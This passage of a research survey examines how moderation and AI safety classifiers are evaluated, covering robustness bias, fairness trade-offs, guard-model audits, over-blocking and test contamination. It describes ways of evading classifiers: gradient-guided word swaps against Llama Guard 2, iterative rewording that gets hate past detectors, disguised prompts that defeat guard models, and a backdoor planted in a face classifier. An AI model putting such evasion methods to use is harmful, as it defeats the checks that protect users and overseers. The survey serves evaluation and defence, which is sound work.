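| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

After ordinary training, the attack succeeded on every image. Adversarial training therefore helped all four classes against the attack, but helped cars far more than cats. On unaltered images, the gap between cats and cars grew from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points. The dataset has the same number of images in each class, so a shortage of cat images can't explain this.

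The error rates for cats and cars both roughly tripled, however, so adversarial training may simply have made the network worse at everything. Xu and colleagues consider this objection and answer it with a theoretical model of two classes, one more varied than the other. Suppose a classifier receives a single number for each input. In the compact class the numbers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and in the varied class they average 6 with a standard deviation of 2. The classes are equally common and normally distributed, and an attacker can shift any number by 1. The classifier assigns everything above a threshold to the varied class:

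| Threshold | Ordinary errors, compact class | Ordinary errors, varied class | Errors under attack, compact class | Errors under attack, varied class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.22 (fewest ordinary errors) | 1.3% | 3.0% | 11.0% | 8.3% |
| 2.66 (fewest errors under attack) | 0.4% | 4.7% | 4.8% | 12.1% |

A shift of 1 is one standard deviation for the compact class but half of one for the varied class. At a threshold of 2.22, the attack multiplies the compact class's errors by more than eight and the varied class's by less than three. The best response is to move the threshold towards the varied class. This lowers the compact class's ordinary errors and raises the varied class's, so the gap widens without both classes getting worse. In the CIFAR-10 experiment all four classes got worse, so a general loss of accuracy probably contributed there too.

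Xu and colleagues reduced the gap but could not remove it. They gave more weight to the classes with the most errors and trained the classifier against larger changes to images from those classes. The worst class's error rate under attack fell from 82.7% to 69.5%, while the average error rate on unaltered images rose from 15.5% to 17.0%. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) reports similar gaps across many datasets and network designs, and attributes them partly to classes that look alike. There too, adjusting the class weights lowered overall accuracy or robustness.

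### Why equal error rates can make attacks easier

A developer who wants the compact and varied classes to have equal error rates without an attack has to move the threshold in the opposite direction, from 2.22 to 2.00. Both classes then have an ordinary error rate of 2.3%, but the change raises the average error rate under attack from 9.7% to 11.3%. The compact class is much more exposed, with an error rate under attack of 15.9%, compared with 6.7% for the varied class.

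*Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Tran, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this result. If two equally common classes have equal error rates, half of all inputs fall on each side of the threshold, so the threshold is the median. The median minimizes the average distance to the inputs, so equal error rates put the boundary as close to them as possible on average.

The proof treats each class as a group and applies to a very simple classifier. Tran and colleagues tested whether the effect also occurs in neural networks by training image classifiers with a penalty for differences in loss between groups. On UTKFace, the penalty reduced the differences between ethnic groups but increased errors on unaltered images. It also increased the share of images that the network classified correctly until an attacker altered them, by up to 9%. A loss function that limits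 the influence of badly misclassified images weakened the effect.

The theory concerns average distance over all inputs and does not show that a small group becomes easier to attack. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025), a review of such conflicts, describes a separate risk for small groups. A fairness constraint gives an underrepresented group more influence on training, which can make that group more susceptible to attack.

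### When an attacker can add training data

That extra influence also gives an attacker a way to damage the whole model. Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, studied attackers who add examples to the training data. They used COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants, and trained simple classifiers with and without a requirement to satisfy equalised odds on the training data. The attacker could not invent records or change labels, only choose which real records to add. The table shows the largest difference in error rates between Black and white defendants on clean test data, before and after the attacker enlarged the training set by 10%:

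| Fairness requirement in training | Gap without attack | Gap after attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 points | 26 points |
| Gap of at most 1 point | 6 points | 37 points |
| No gap | 7 points | 53 points |

The most effective attack mostly added records from the smallest subgroup, Black defendants with the rarer label. The unconstrained classifier got nearly all of the added records wrong and in effect ignored them. Because errors on such a small subgroup produce a large gap, the constrained classifiers fitted some of the added records and became less accurate elsewhere, especially for the white majority. When the attacker added 20%, their accuracy approached that of a classifier that gives everyone the same label.

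The experiment favoured the attacker in some respects. Chang and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the training data and the fairness requirement. They also removed hard-to-classify records from the clean data but let the attacker use them.

Other fairness methods may not have this weakness. *Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025) describes a method that removes demographic information from the numerical summaries of CT scans before training a classifier to predict lung cancer. When the researchers randomly flipped the labels of male patients, the fairness gap between the sexes approached its maximum of 1 with the original summaries but never exceeded 0.046 with the altered ones. If a classifier can't tell the sexes apart, the flipped labels will probably cause errors for both, so a small gap does not show that its predictions remained accurate.

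### Do recent experiments show the same pattern?

A model's robustness can differ between classes of image. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) calculated a guaranteed level of robustness for each class in 22 models from RobustBench. Cats were the weakest class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models, and dogs in the other four. Two of the five ImageNet models scored zero for at least one class, although their average scores were well above zero.

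Shah and colleagues also conclude that more robust models have larger gaps between classes, but their evidence for this is weaker. Their score depends on a model's confidence, so a confident model can have both a high average and a large gap. The CIFAR-10 model with the largest gap (0.43) had the second highest average score but ranked 13th of 17 by accuracy under attack, just below the model with the smallest gap (0.11). On a relative measure of inequality, the model with the smallest gap is the more unequal of the two.

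For groups of people, recent results are fewer and harder to interpret. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, attacked four toxicity classifiers by replacing words, using the classifiers' gradients to choose the replacements. The attack succeeded on 33% to 69% of comments, and on 80.5% for Llama Guard 2, a guard model from Meta. They then switched off the two parts of each toxicity classifier that contributed most to the attack's success, and measured how many of the successfully attacked comments it now classified correctly.

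For one classifier, this repair recovered 67% of the comments overall but only 50% of those that mentioned Black people. On another dataset, the share recovered ranged from about 10% for statements about Chinese people to more than 40% for those about Native Americans. These differences measure how well the repair worked for each group. Furniturewala and Zubiaga interpret them as unequal vulnerability to attack, but the attack could have succeeded equally often against every group. Some of the recovery rates, including one of 100%, are also based on fewer than 30 attacked comments.

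*FIDA* (2026) reports attack success by group. Its attack plants a hidden weakness in a face classifier's feature extractor, so that a particular change to a photograph makes the classifier label the person as white. It succeeded on 99.1% to 99.7% of photographs in each of the four other racial groups. With success rates this close to 100%, the groups could hardly differ, so a weaker attack might still reveal a bias. *PRSM* (2025) tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using ordinary paraphrases of search queries rather than attacks. It found small but consistent gender differences in how stable the results were.

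These studies give reason to check each new classifier for robustness bias, but they do not show that current text classifiers are generally easier to attack on inputs about particular groups.

### Reporting attack success by group

To detect robustness bias, testers need to attack inputs about every group with the same method and the same number of tries. Suppose they write 200 hateful posts about each of two groups from the same templates, and a program then rewords every post that the classifier catches:

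| | Posts about group A | Posts about group B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed as written | 20 of 200 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Caught as written, missed after rewording | 36 of 180 (20%) | 108 of 180 (60%) |
| Missed in total | 56 of 200 (28%) | 128 of 200 (64%) |

An ordinary test would show a 10% miss rate for both groups, but someone who keeps rewording posts can get more than twice as many posts about group B past the filter as posts about group A. The attack success rate alone would also be misleading because, like the error finding rate, it excludes posts that the classifier missed before any rewording.

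Testers should also report how often minor edits cause a classifier to flag harmless posts about each group. In one of Furniturewala and Zubiaga's examples, a classifier passed a harmless complaint about the immigration system in "the USA" but flagged it when the text said "the us". A user could easily make such a small change by accident.

Developers need to recheck a classifier's ordinary error rates for each group after training it to resist attacks, and to repeat the attacks after training it to equalise those error rates.

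## How do current moderation and safety classifiers perform on these tests?

Current classifiers catch most openly hateful English, but many miss hostility phrased as an argument, do worse in other languages, or block harmless inputs that look dangerous. The evidence comes from separate audits of different systems, so it shows which inputs cause errors more reliably than it ranks the classifiers.

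### Five commercial moderation services

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) tested Perspective and the moderation services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI with more than five million queries. It used four existing datasets with roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. The table shows the error rates on three of them. Civil Comments contains long online comments with explicit hate. ToxiGen contains implicit hate, much of it written by a language model, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contains implicit hate and stereotypes from real posts.

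| Service | Civil Comments: hate missed | Civil Comments: harmless flagged | ToxiGen: hate missed | ToxiGen: harmless flagged | SBIC: hate missed | SBIC: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8.1% | 7.5% | 51.9% | 7.2% | 25.1% | 12.9% |
| Google | 1.8% | 58.4% | 35.5% | 39.1% | 22.4% | 50.3% |
| Microsoft | 28.1% | 20.4% | 63.9% | 16.4% | 42.0% | 32.0% |
| OpenAI | 25.6% | 17.1% | about 54% | 5.6% | 53.4% | 9.0% |
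| Perspective | 20.9% | 3.3% | 75.4% | 1.2% | 55.0% | 21.8% |

The published miss rate for OpenAI on ToxiGen is 33.2%, but the published accuracy of 70.3% implies a miss rate of about 54%, which is the figure in the table.

Every service missed a larger share of the implicit hate than of the explicit hate. Google's service missed the least, but only because it flagged so much, including more than half of the harmless comments in Civil Comments.

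Some misses happen because the threshold is too high. Perspective missed three quarters of the hate in ToxiGen, but its AUC there was 0.83, so it usually scored a hateful statement above a harmless one. It flagged only 1.2% of harmless statements, so a lower threshold could have caught more hate without flagging too many of them. Google's AUC on the fourth dataset, HateXplain, was 0.52, barely better than guessing, so no threshold would separate hateful text from harmless text well.

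Google's service also had the worst result for a single group. It flagged 385 of ToxiGen's 400 statements about Jewish people, including at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

Hartmann and colleagues tested whether the names of groups caused such errors by replacing terms for minorities with terms for the corresponding majorities in about 35,000 pairs of sentences. The word "gay" raised a sentence's score by 0.24 on average, while the broader label "LGBTQ+" raised it by only 0.05. Terms for Latin American people usually scored slightly lower than the corresponding terms for white people. The swaps affected OpenAI's scores least. They also used SHAP, a method that hides different words and measures how the score changes. Of the 50 groups of words that contributed most to Google's false positives on ToxiGen, 26 named an identity.

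They then read 928 false positives and 1,086 misses and sorted them by cause. Neutral statements that merely named a group made up 15% to 27% of the false positives for four of the services, and 6% for Perspective. Counter-speech made up 6% to 9% of false positives for every service, and reclaimed slurs up to 10%. Implicit hate made up 19% to 28% of the misses, and misspellings at most 3%.

These percentages are shares of the errors, not failure rates. If counter-speech is rare in the datasets, it will account for few errors even if a service blocks all of it. The audit shows that the services still make these mistakes, but measuring how often requires a functional test. Some of the "errors" may also be correct decisions, since the two readers judged 2% to 13% of each service's false positives to be hateful.

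The audit ran its queries from March to August 2024. It lists model dates for only two of the services, both in 2023, because the other companies disclosed none. Perspective is about to close, but anyone who plans to rely on one of the other services should retest it.

### Hostility phrased as an argument

A post can appeal to a shared value such as public safety and lead readers to conclude that a group should be excluded, without a slur or a threat. Discourse researchers call this soft hate speech. To test whether classifiers recognise it, Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026), in *SoftHateBench*, took 4,745 hateful posts from existing datasets and had language models rewrite each one as an argument for the same position. They also made two subtler versions of every argument, one with a vaguer reference to the group and one that only hints at the hostility. These are the shares that some of the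 12 models flagged:

| Model | Original posts | Arguments | Vaguer group | Hinted hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateRoBERTa | 68.9% | 12.3% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 71.2% | 16.5% | 5.2% | 0.6% |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 82.2% | 61.1% | 37.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 57.9% | 27.7% | 70.8% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 91.6% | 70.4% | 49.4% | 49.8% |
| Average of all 12 | 76.8% | 43.5% | 32.9% | 21.2% |

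HateRoBERTa is a conventional hate speech classifier. The next three are small guard models, with their sizes in billions of parameters in brackets, and GPT-5 mini is a general language model.

Part of the drop comes from invalid test cases. Three annotators checked 500 cases of each kind, and a majority could infer a hostile position in 85% of the arguments, 76% of those that referred to the group more vaguely and 64% of those that only hinted at hostility. The models caught on average at most about 51%, 43% and 33% of the valid cases, assuming that every case they flagged was valid. This decline is less steep, but the models still missed more than half of the valid cases of the two subtler kinds.

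Qwen3Guard did better on arguments that refer to a vaguer group than on the original posts, but this result is hard to interpret because Su and colleagues also did not measure false positives.

In a further experiment, three of the language models received each text together with the unstated premise that links it to the hostile conclusion. One model then flagged 92.4% of the hinted cases, up from 23.0% without the premise. Su and colleagues conclude that the models can recognise hostility but fail to infer the missing premise. However, a premise such as "this group harms the community" is itself openly hostile, so the model may have reacted to the added sentence without connecting it to the original text.

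Whether a missed post counts as an error depends on the platform's rules. Su and colleagues describe soft hate as complying with explicit policies. The models did worst on politics and social class, where the arguments most resemble ordinary debate. A platform that allows people to argue for less immigration might not want its classifier to flag some of these posts. Röttger and colleagues kept this kind of dispute out of HateCheck by requiring clear labels.

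### Hate written by language models

Language models can produce hateful text in large quantities, but most detectors were trained on text written by people. *HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on 7,838 texts about 34 groups, generated by six language models and labelled by hand. Of these texts, 3,641 were hateful. The best detectors were TweetHate, with an F1 of 0.86, and OpenAI's moderation service, with 0.85. A detector from Vidgen and colleagues' project and Perspective both scored about 0.82. Detectors generally did better on these texts than on posts written by people, where Perspective's F1 was 0.68.

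The results varied with the model that wrote the text. Perspective's F1 fell from 0.88 on texts by GPT-3.5 to 0.62 on texts by its successor, GPT-4, and that of OpenAI's service fell from 0.91 to 0.66. TweetHate's hardly changed (0.84 to 0.82). Shen and colleagues take the declines as a sign that detectors become less effective on text from newer models.

Perspective's accuracy on harmless texts fell from 81.5% for those written by GPT-3.5 to 46.3% for those written by GPT-4. Together with the F1 scores and class sizes, this implies that it caught about 94% of GPT-3.5's hateful texts and 98% of GPT-4's, so the whole decline in its performance came from false alarms. Swearing appeared in 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's, and some of these texts were emphatic praise. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Perspective confused swearing with hate, but it does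 not show that newer models write hate that Perspective can't detect. Both language models are also several generations old.

Shen and colleagues used programs that kept rewording hateful texts to get them past three detectors, and most of the texts got through all three.

### Results by language

*SEAHateCheck* has functional tests in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, and its developers ran the same 12 language models on an earlier suite for four languages of Singapore. Native speakers edited machine translations of HateCheck's templates, and a case counted only if three annotators agreed on its label. The table shows F1 scores on the template-based cases, before any extra training:

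| Language | Weakest model | Average of 12 | Strongest model (o3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 72.4% | 77.6% | 87.6% |
| Indonesian | 65.1% | 74.2% | 89.0% |
| Singlish | 64.2% | 73.8% | 83.1% |
| Malay | 64.3% | 72.3% | 85.9% |
| Thai | 57.1% | 71.3% | 80.2% |
| Mandarin | 61.7% | 70.2% | 83.3% |
| Tamil | 54.9% | 69.1% | 86.0% |
| Tagalog | 53.8% | 66.7% | 82.6% |

The hardest language depends on the model. Among the four new languages, eight models scored lowest in Tagalog, but the four strongest models scored lowest in Thai. Better models also had smaller gaps between languages. OpenAI's o3 scored nearly as high in Tamil as in Vietnamese, while the lowest scores in those languages were more than 17 points apart. These results are less directly comparable with those for Singlish and Mandarin, because only those two suites include a full set of altered spellings, which made them harder.

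Results across the functional tests resemble the 2021 results in English. Most models did well on direct threats, slurs and hateful profanity in every language. They did worst on counter-speech that quotes or mentions hate to condemn it, and also had trouble with harmless sentences that negate a hateful one. Models did less well on some groups, including disabled people, people living with HIV and vulnerable workers, who probably appear less often in training data than religious and ethnic groups do.

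Training the nine open models on up to 5,000 labelled social media posts per language had mixed effects. SeaLion, a model built for the region, rose from 58.4% to 74.0% in Tagalog. Gemma rose from 83.1% to 88.7% in Vietnamese but fell from 77.0% to 65.0% in Mandarin, possibly because the training posts lacked the altered spellings in the test. Counter-speech scores improved in several languages but stayed below chance for many models. The training posts contained plenty of open hate but few examples of people objecting to it, so more data of the same kind would probably not solve the problem.

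Developers can't safely infer a classifier's performance in one language from its score in another. On TRACE, a test suite for guard models in English and Chinese, 17 of 18 guard models had higher F1 scores on Chinese prompts than on English ones. On RabakBench, several guard models that worked in Singlish caught almost nothing in Tamil.

### What guard models miss

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested guard models on three kinds of text: the user's prompt, the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers, and the answer itself. The reasoning needs its own test because a model may work through a harmful plan there and then refuse in its answer. The suite has 1,993 prompts, with harmless ones from real conversations and harmful ones from an existing attack suite, and 5,000 sets of reasoning and answers from four models. Three other language models voted on the labels,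 and people labelled the cases for which the voters could not quote supporting evidence. These are some of the F1 scores, with the score of a guard that flags everything added for comparison:

| Guard model | Prompts | Reasoning | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard (8B) | 91.2% | 82.6% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 88.4% | 75.7% | 83.6% |
| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | 88.3% | 84.3% | 86.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 87.0% | 79.6% | 81.4% |
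| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 66.5% | 50.7% | 62.9% |
| Average of all 18 | 75.8% | 66.3% | 70.5% |
| Flagging everything | about 73% | about 63% | about 62% |

On prompts and reasoning, the average guard model scored only three points higher than one that flags everything, though the best did much better. Most models did worst on reasoning.

Guards differ widely in how often they block safe content and miss unsafe content. ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 2 blocked a far larger share of safe content than they missed of unsafe content, while Llama Guard 4, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard did the reverse. PolyGuard was the most balanced on prompts, missing 9.6% of unsafe ones and blocking 9.1% of safe ones. At that rate, a chatbot that receives a million harmless prompts a day would block about 91,000 of them, which few companies would accept.

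Disguised prompts remain a serious weakness for guard models. PolyGuard's F1 on reasoning fell to 15.3% and YuFeng-XGuard's to 38.9% against the most effective of the suite's ten attack strategies. The average over all ten strategies understates this weakness. The prompts are also published, so guards may do worse on new ones.

### Which harmless prompts do guard models block?

A guard's false positive rate depends heavily on how dangerous the harmless prompts look. In the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), Llama Guard 3 flagged an average of 0.06% of queries from five ordinary datasets, mainly maths problems, programming tasks and general questions. Testing only on data like these would miss false alarms on harmless prompts that look dangerous.

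Guards with similar F1 scores can still differ widely in how many harmless prompts they block. *Exstill* (2026) compares a new guard, Polyglot-DC2-Guard, with its competitors on a set of harder, harmless prompts. The new guard flagged 9.8% of them, while gpt-oss-safeguard and two versions of Qwen3Guard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%. On standard English prompts, the new guard and the larger Qwen3Guard have almost the same F1 (88.9% and 89.9%), but the new guard blocked less than half as many of the harmless prompts. These figures come from the new guard's developers, who had an interest in the result.

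Guards make some of these errors because they react to individual words. NotInject is a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a language model's input. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the false positive rate of IBM's Granite guard rose from 1.8% for prompts with one such word to 10.6% for prompts with three. Qwen3Guard's rose from zero to 3.5%, and Llama Guard 4's from zero to 2.7%. The percentages imply about 113 prompts in each group, so Granite's errors rose from 2 to 12. Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4 made only 4 and 3 errors on the prompts with three such words, so their increases are weak evidence by themselves.

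ShieldGemma flagged none of the NotInject prompts, even though it was one of the guards that blocked too much on *TRACE*. A guard can allow one kind of harmless prompt but wrongly block another, so testers need several kinds, including some from the service's own users.

### Safeguards on the newest models

Companies that release the most capable models also place classifiers around them, but the published results on these classifiers are less detailed. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with a classifier that blocked almost all questions about biology and passed them to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic expected many false positives but thought misuse, such as help with a biological weapon, could do much more harm, which is an example of severity weighting.

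In August the company retrained the classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses, and diverted biology requests fell by about 85%. The company reports that the new version still generally catches harmful requests but gives no miss rate. Without one, outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from a better classifier and how much from more lenient rules.

Other changes went in the opposite direction. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes a new cybersecurity classifier that flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The system card for Fable 5.1, a report on the model's safety tests, explains that Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the model was more capable. It reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but the safeguards still trigger more often than Opus 5's. The card counts a blocked request as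 a false positive only if the classifier wasn't intended to block that use, so a harmless request in an area that Anthropic blocks on purpose doesn't count as an error.

Outside tests give some idea of that inconvenience. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a report from deeplearning.ai, Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when its safeguards interfered. The size of the drop depends partly on how testers score questions the safeguards divert. On a second benchmark, which tests AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, the replacement model passed 17.6% of the diverted tasks, and the combined rate was 22.0%. If the combined rate is a weighted average, the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks.

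In the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports that the model very rarely refuses harmless prompts in its standard safety tests. Most of the blocking that users experience comes from the classifiers around the model, so a test has to cover the whole system and not only the model's refusals.

### What has changed since 2021

Classifiers have improved most clearly on short English sentences like those in HateCheck, where the best balanced accuracy rose from 69% in 2021 to almost 97% in 2026. But many services use smaller or older classifiers, and in 2024 neutral mentions were still a common source of false alarms in commercial moderation.

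Classifiers have improved less evenly on counter-speech. In 2021, Perspective wrongly flagged 84% of the counter-speech cases that quote hate. One of the 2026 models still flagged 16%, and models tested in Southeast Asian languages often did worse than chance. Reclaimed slurs also still cause false alarms, though there is less evidence about them, partly because the Southeast Asian suites left them out for lack of local equivalents. Classifiers also still treat groups unequally, with extra misses for hate against women in 2026.

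Only newer suites test for soft hate, harmful reasoning and over-blocked biology questions. Harmful reasoning and the blocking of biology questions to a chatbot are new problems that detectors did not face in 2021, but soft hate existed before these suites tested for it. One version of HateBERT, a detector from 2021, caught 25% of the original posts in SoftHateBench and none of the arguments. The recent language models that caught half or more of the arguments are therefore an improvement on it, even though their scores are low compared with those on HateCheck.

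## When does a score on a test suite mislead?

Scores on HateCheck have risen sharply since 2021, but a higher score on a suite doesn't always mean a better classifier. For example, the model's training data may have included the test cases, or the suite's labels may follow a definition that its users don't share.

### When a model has already seen the cases

Published test cases can end up in training data, and a model that has memorised an answer doesn't need to work it out. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found direct evidence of memorisation in base models, the general-purpose models that developers adapt into chatbots and guard models. The researchers gave four public base models a few solved examples from a test and one new question, then let them keep writing after the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test with their answers, and repeated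 a typo from the original. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, and 85% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a science test. A DeepSeek model reproduced 9% of the HumanEval problems and none of the OpenBookQA questions.

The researchers then recalculated each model's average score on 20 tests, counting every reproduced question as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first place to last, while the other three models lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points. The penalty is harsh, since ERNIE could probably have answered some of those questions anyway. But the method can also miss leaks, because it detects only near-exact copies.

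The same thing could happen to HateCheck, whose cases are public. This experiment doesn't show that it has, because none of the 20 tests was a suite for classifiers.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) looked for signs of the problem in ten guard models. Of the 1,445 test prompts, 1,300 came from public datasets and 145 were new. Every model was less accurate on the new prompts, and the largest drop was 57 percentage points. However, about 38% of the public prompts were harmless, but only 7% of the new ones were, so a guard that rarely flags anything would score higher on the public set even if it had memorised nothing. The last two columns of this table correct for this difference by estimating the share of harmful prompts that each guard caught, assuming that it handled harmless prompts equally well in both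 sets.

| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 91% | about 30% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | about 38% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8B) | 84.8% | 46.9% | about 83% | about 44% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | about 19% |
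| Granite Guardian 3.2 (5B) | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | about 49% |

Llama Guard 3's gap of 26 points nearly disappears, but Qwen3Guard's remains very large.

Young acknowledges that even the remaining gaps don't prove that the guards had memorised public prompts. The new prompts may be harder, because they disguise a harmful aim as a business or research question, while many public prompts state it openly. It is also debatable whether some of the new prompts are harmful. One asks how to get access to a company's vendor database, which an honest supplier might want to know. To separate memorisation from difficulty, a tester would need new prompts of the same kind as the public ones.

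*GuardNet* (2026) reports a more extreme contrast, in which a widely used detector of prompt attacks had a perfect F1 on a test that overlapped with public data and an F1 of zero on 200 prompts published after the detector's release. *GuardNet* treats this as evidence of memorisation. But the 200 prompts come from a set of plain requests, some harmful and some harmless, and a detector built to spot trick wording might let plain requests through by design.

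### What a classifier learns from the suite itself

Developers can also deliberately train a classifier on a suite, to fix the classifier's faults or raise its score. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HateCheck*, tested what classifiers learn from such training. They took BERT models already trained on the two tweet datasets from the original HateCheck study and trained them further on part of HateCheck. In separate experiments, they held out each of the 29 functional tests, each of the seven target groups, and each of 11 classes of related tests, such as the two tests about negation.

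The models improved on target groups they had not seen, which is unsurprising because HateCheck uses the same sentences for every group. They also improved, though somewhat less, on functional tests they had not seen, which suggests that some learning carried over between related behaviours. For instance, a model trained on harmless negated sentences could apply some of what it learned to hateful ones. But when the researchers left a whole class of tests out of training, accuracy on that class did not improve. A developer who trains on a suite therefore can't assume that the classifier will get better at anything the suite leaves out.

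After the extra training on HateCheck, performance on ordinary tweets fell significantly in both datasets. In one case, the model gave a harmless scholarship request with spaces between its letters a 98% probability of being harmless before the training and only 1% afterwards. All of HateCheck's altered spellings are in hateful sentences, so the model had probably learned that odd spacing means hate. Because the HateCheck training came last, it may also have overwritten part of what the models had learned about tweets.

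Harmless sentences with the same altered spellings would remove this shortcut. A more general precaution is to keep some classes of tests out of training and rerun the ordinary test after every change. Luz de Araujo and Roth later developed this into a scoring method that measures how well a model handles behaviours left out of its training, and applied it to three other language tasks.

Training on attacks written by people can have a similar result. Vidgen and colleagues' detectors improved greatly on HateCheck over four rounds of attacks, but the gain did not carry over when Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested detectors from those rounds on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. The first round's detector had an average F1 of 0.60, and the later ones had between 0.55 and 0.59. The later detectors also changed their decisions more often when a newly coined word replaced a familiar one.

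### How rewording a template changes the result

Of the 13 rewordings that changed Seshadri and colleagues' conclusion about gender bias in sentiment analysis, nine removed a significant tendency to rate sentences about men more positively, three produced such a tendency where there had been none, and one reversed its direction. A result that stops being significant may only have been close to the significance threshold, but a reversal is harder to explain that way.

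Rewording the toxicity test more than doubled the total gap in false negative rates between identity terms, but it reduced the total gap in false positive rates from 7.69 to 5.78. A developer who set a limit on either total could have released the classifier after one version of the test and held it back after the other.

Adding more cases from the same template doesn't make a score less misleading. Another of the tests, which checks whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, has about two million cases, all from a single template. Seshadri and colleagues compared the model's accuracy on sentences with female words and on sentences with male words. The difference was −11.4 percentage points when the template was in the active voice and +17.5 points when it was in the passive.

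Some of these changes, such as a change of tense, may alter more than the wording. However, Seshadri and colleagues had experts review the new versions, and they did not choose the wordings to fool the models. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022) reached conclusions consistent with theirs, using a wider set of models and more varied sentence structures. Seshadri and colleagues recommend using hand-written datasets where suitable ones exist, and otherwise writing more varied templates. Testers can also write several wordings of each template before they see any results, then report the range of scores as well as the average.

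### The dispute over cases collected against a model

If testers keep only the cases that one model gets wrong, that model will do badly on them. Suppose detectors A and B each misclassify 10% of inputs, and their errors are independent. On a suite made entirely of A's errors, A scores 0% and B scores 90%, although the two are equally accurate overall.

One of Bowman and Dahl's central objections to adversarial data collection, in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021), is that a model can top the leaderboard by making different errors from the model used to collect the cases, even if it makes no fewer. They also argue that the method removes whatever the collection model already handles well, so a new model could fail at a basic skill without losing any points. They prefer test sets that cover the whole task, with carefully checked labels and enough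 cases to detect small improvements. Such test sets are expensive, and Bowman and Dahl estimate that 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million, even on optimistic assumptions.

Kiela and colleagues, who built the Dynabench website for collecting adversarial cases, accept that the data may depend too heavily on the model under attack. Their main remedy is to have writers attack several models of different designs at once. They would also test each new model on every earlier round and on good fixed test sets, and combine adversarial cases with natural ones. They think it would be unwise to discard old tests because new ones exist, just as it is in software engineering.

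Defenders also point out that training on these cases can improve models. Models trained on the data from *Adversarial NLI* (2019), an early project of this kind, achieved the best results of the time on existing tests of the same task. This suggests that the writers had found general weaknesses in models, not only quirks of one model. But data that is useful for training can still be unsuitable for ranking models.

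In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested the ranking problem directly. They used each of 18 models in turn to filter the easy items out of four existing test sets, then ran all 18 on the remaining items. Filtering with a stronger model left items that were harder for almost all the models. On one test with three possible answers per item, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model.

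The rankings, however, changed with the choice of filtering model. Models dropped several places when the filter used the same underlying model as they did, except for the weakest, which were already at or near the bottom. The filtering also favoured items on which human annotators had disagreed, so the rankings depended heavily on the most debatable labels.

There is less evidence about cases written by people. In two rounds of *Adversarial NLI*, most models scored near chance, while the model the writers had attacked scored clearly below it. Phang and colleagues had only a few such datasets to study and drew no firm conclusion from them.

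Bowman and Dahl write about benchmarks that guide a whole research field. A moderation team looking for faults in its own detector has good reason to collect the cases it gets wrong. Bowman and Dahl's objection applies once the team uses those cases to compare its detector with a competitor's. For that purpose, they suggest periodic competitions that compare how hard it is to find valid failures in each system. Ziegler and colleagues' experiment is a small example of how this could work. They randomly assigned attackers to classifiers and measured the time per success.

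### Errors that are really disagreements

Bowman and Dahl distinguish three problems with labels. An annotator may make a careless mistake, the instructions may be unclear, or careful people may reasonably interpret the same text differently. More annotators can correct for careless mistakes, and better instructions can clear up confusion about the task. Careful people will still disagree about some texts, and a majority vote hides that disagreement.

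A score can mislead when the test defines a category differently from the training labels, as can happen with Perspective. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the instructions let annotators apply the label if either part was true. A rude comment that nobody would leave over could therefore count as toxic in the training data but not under the published definition. A tester who scored Perspective against the published definition would count some correct applications of the labelling rule as errors.

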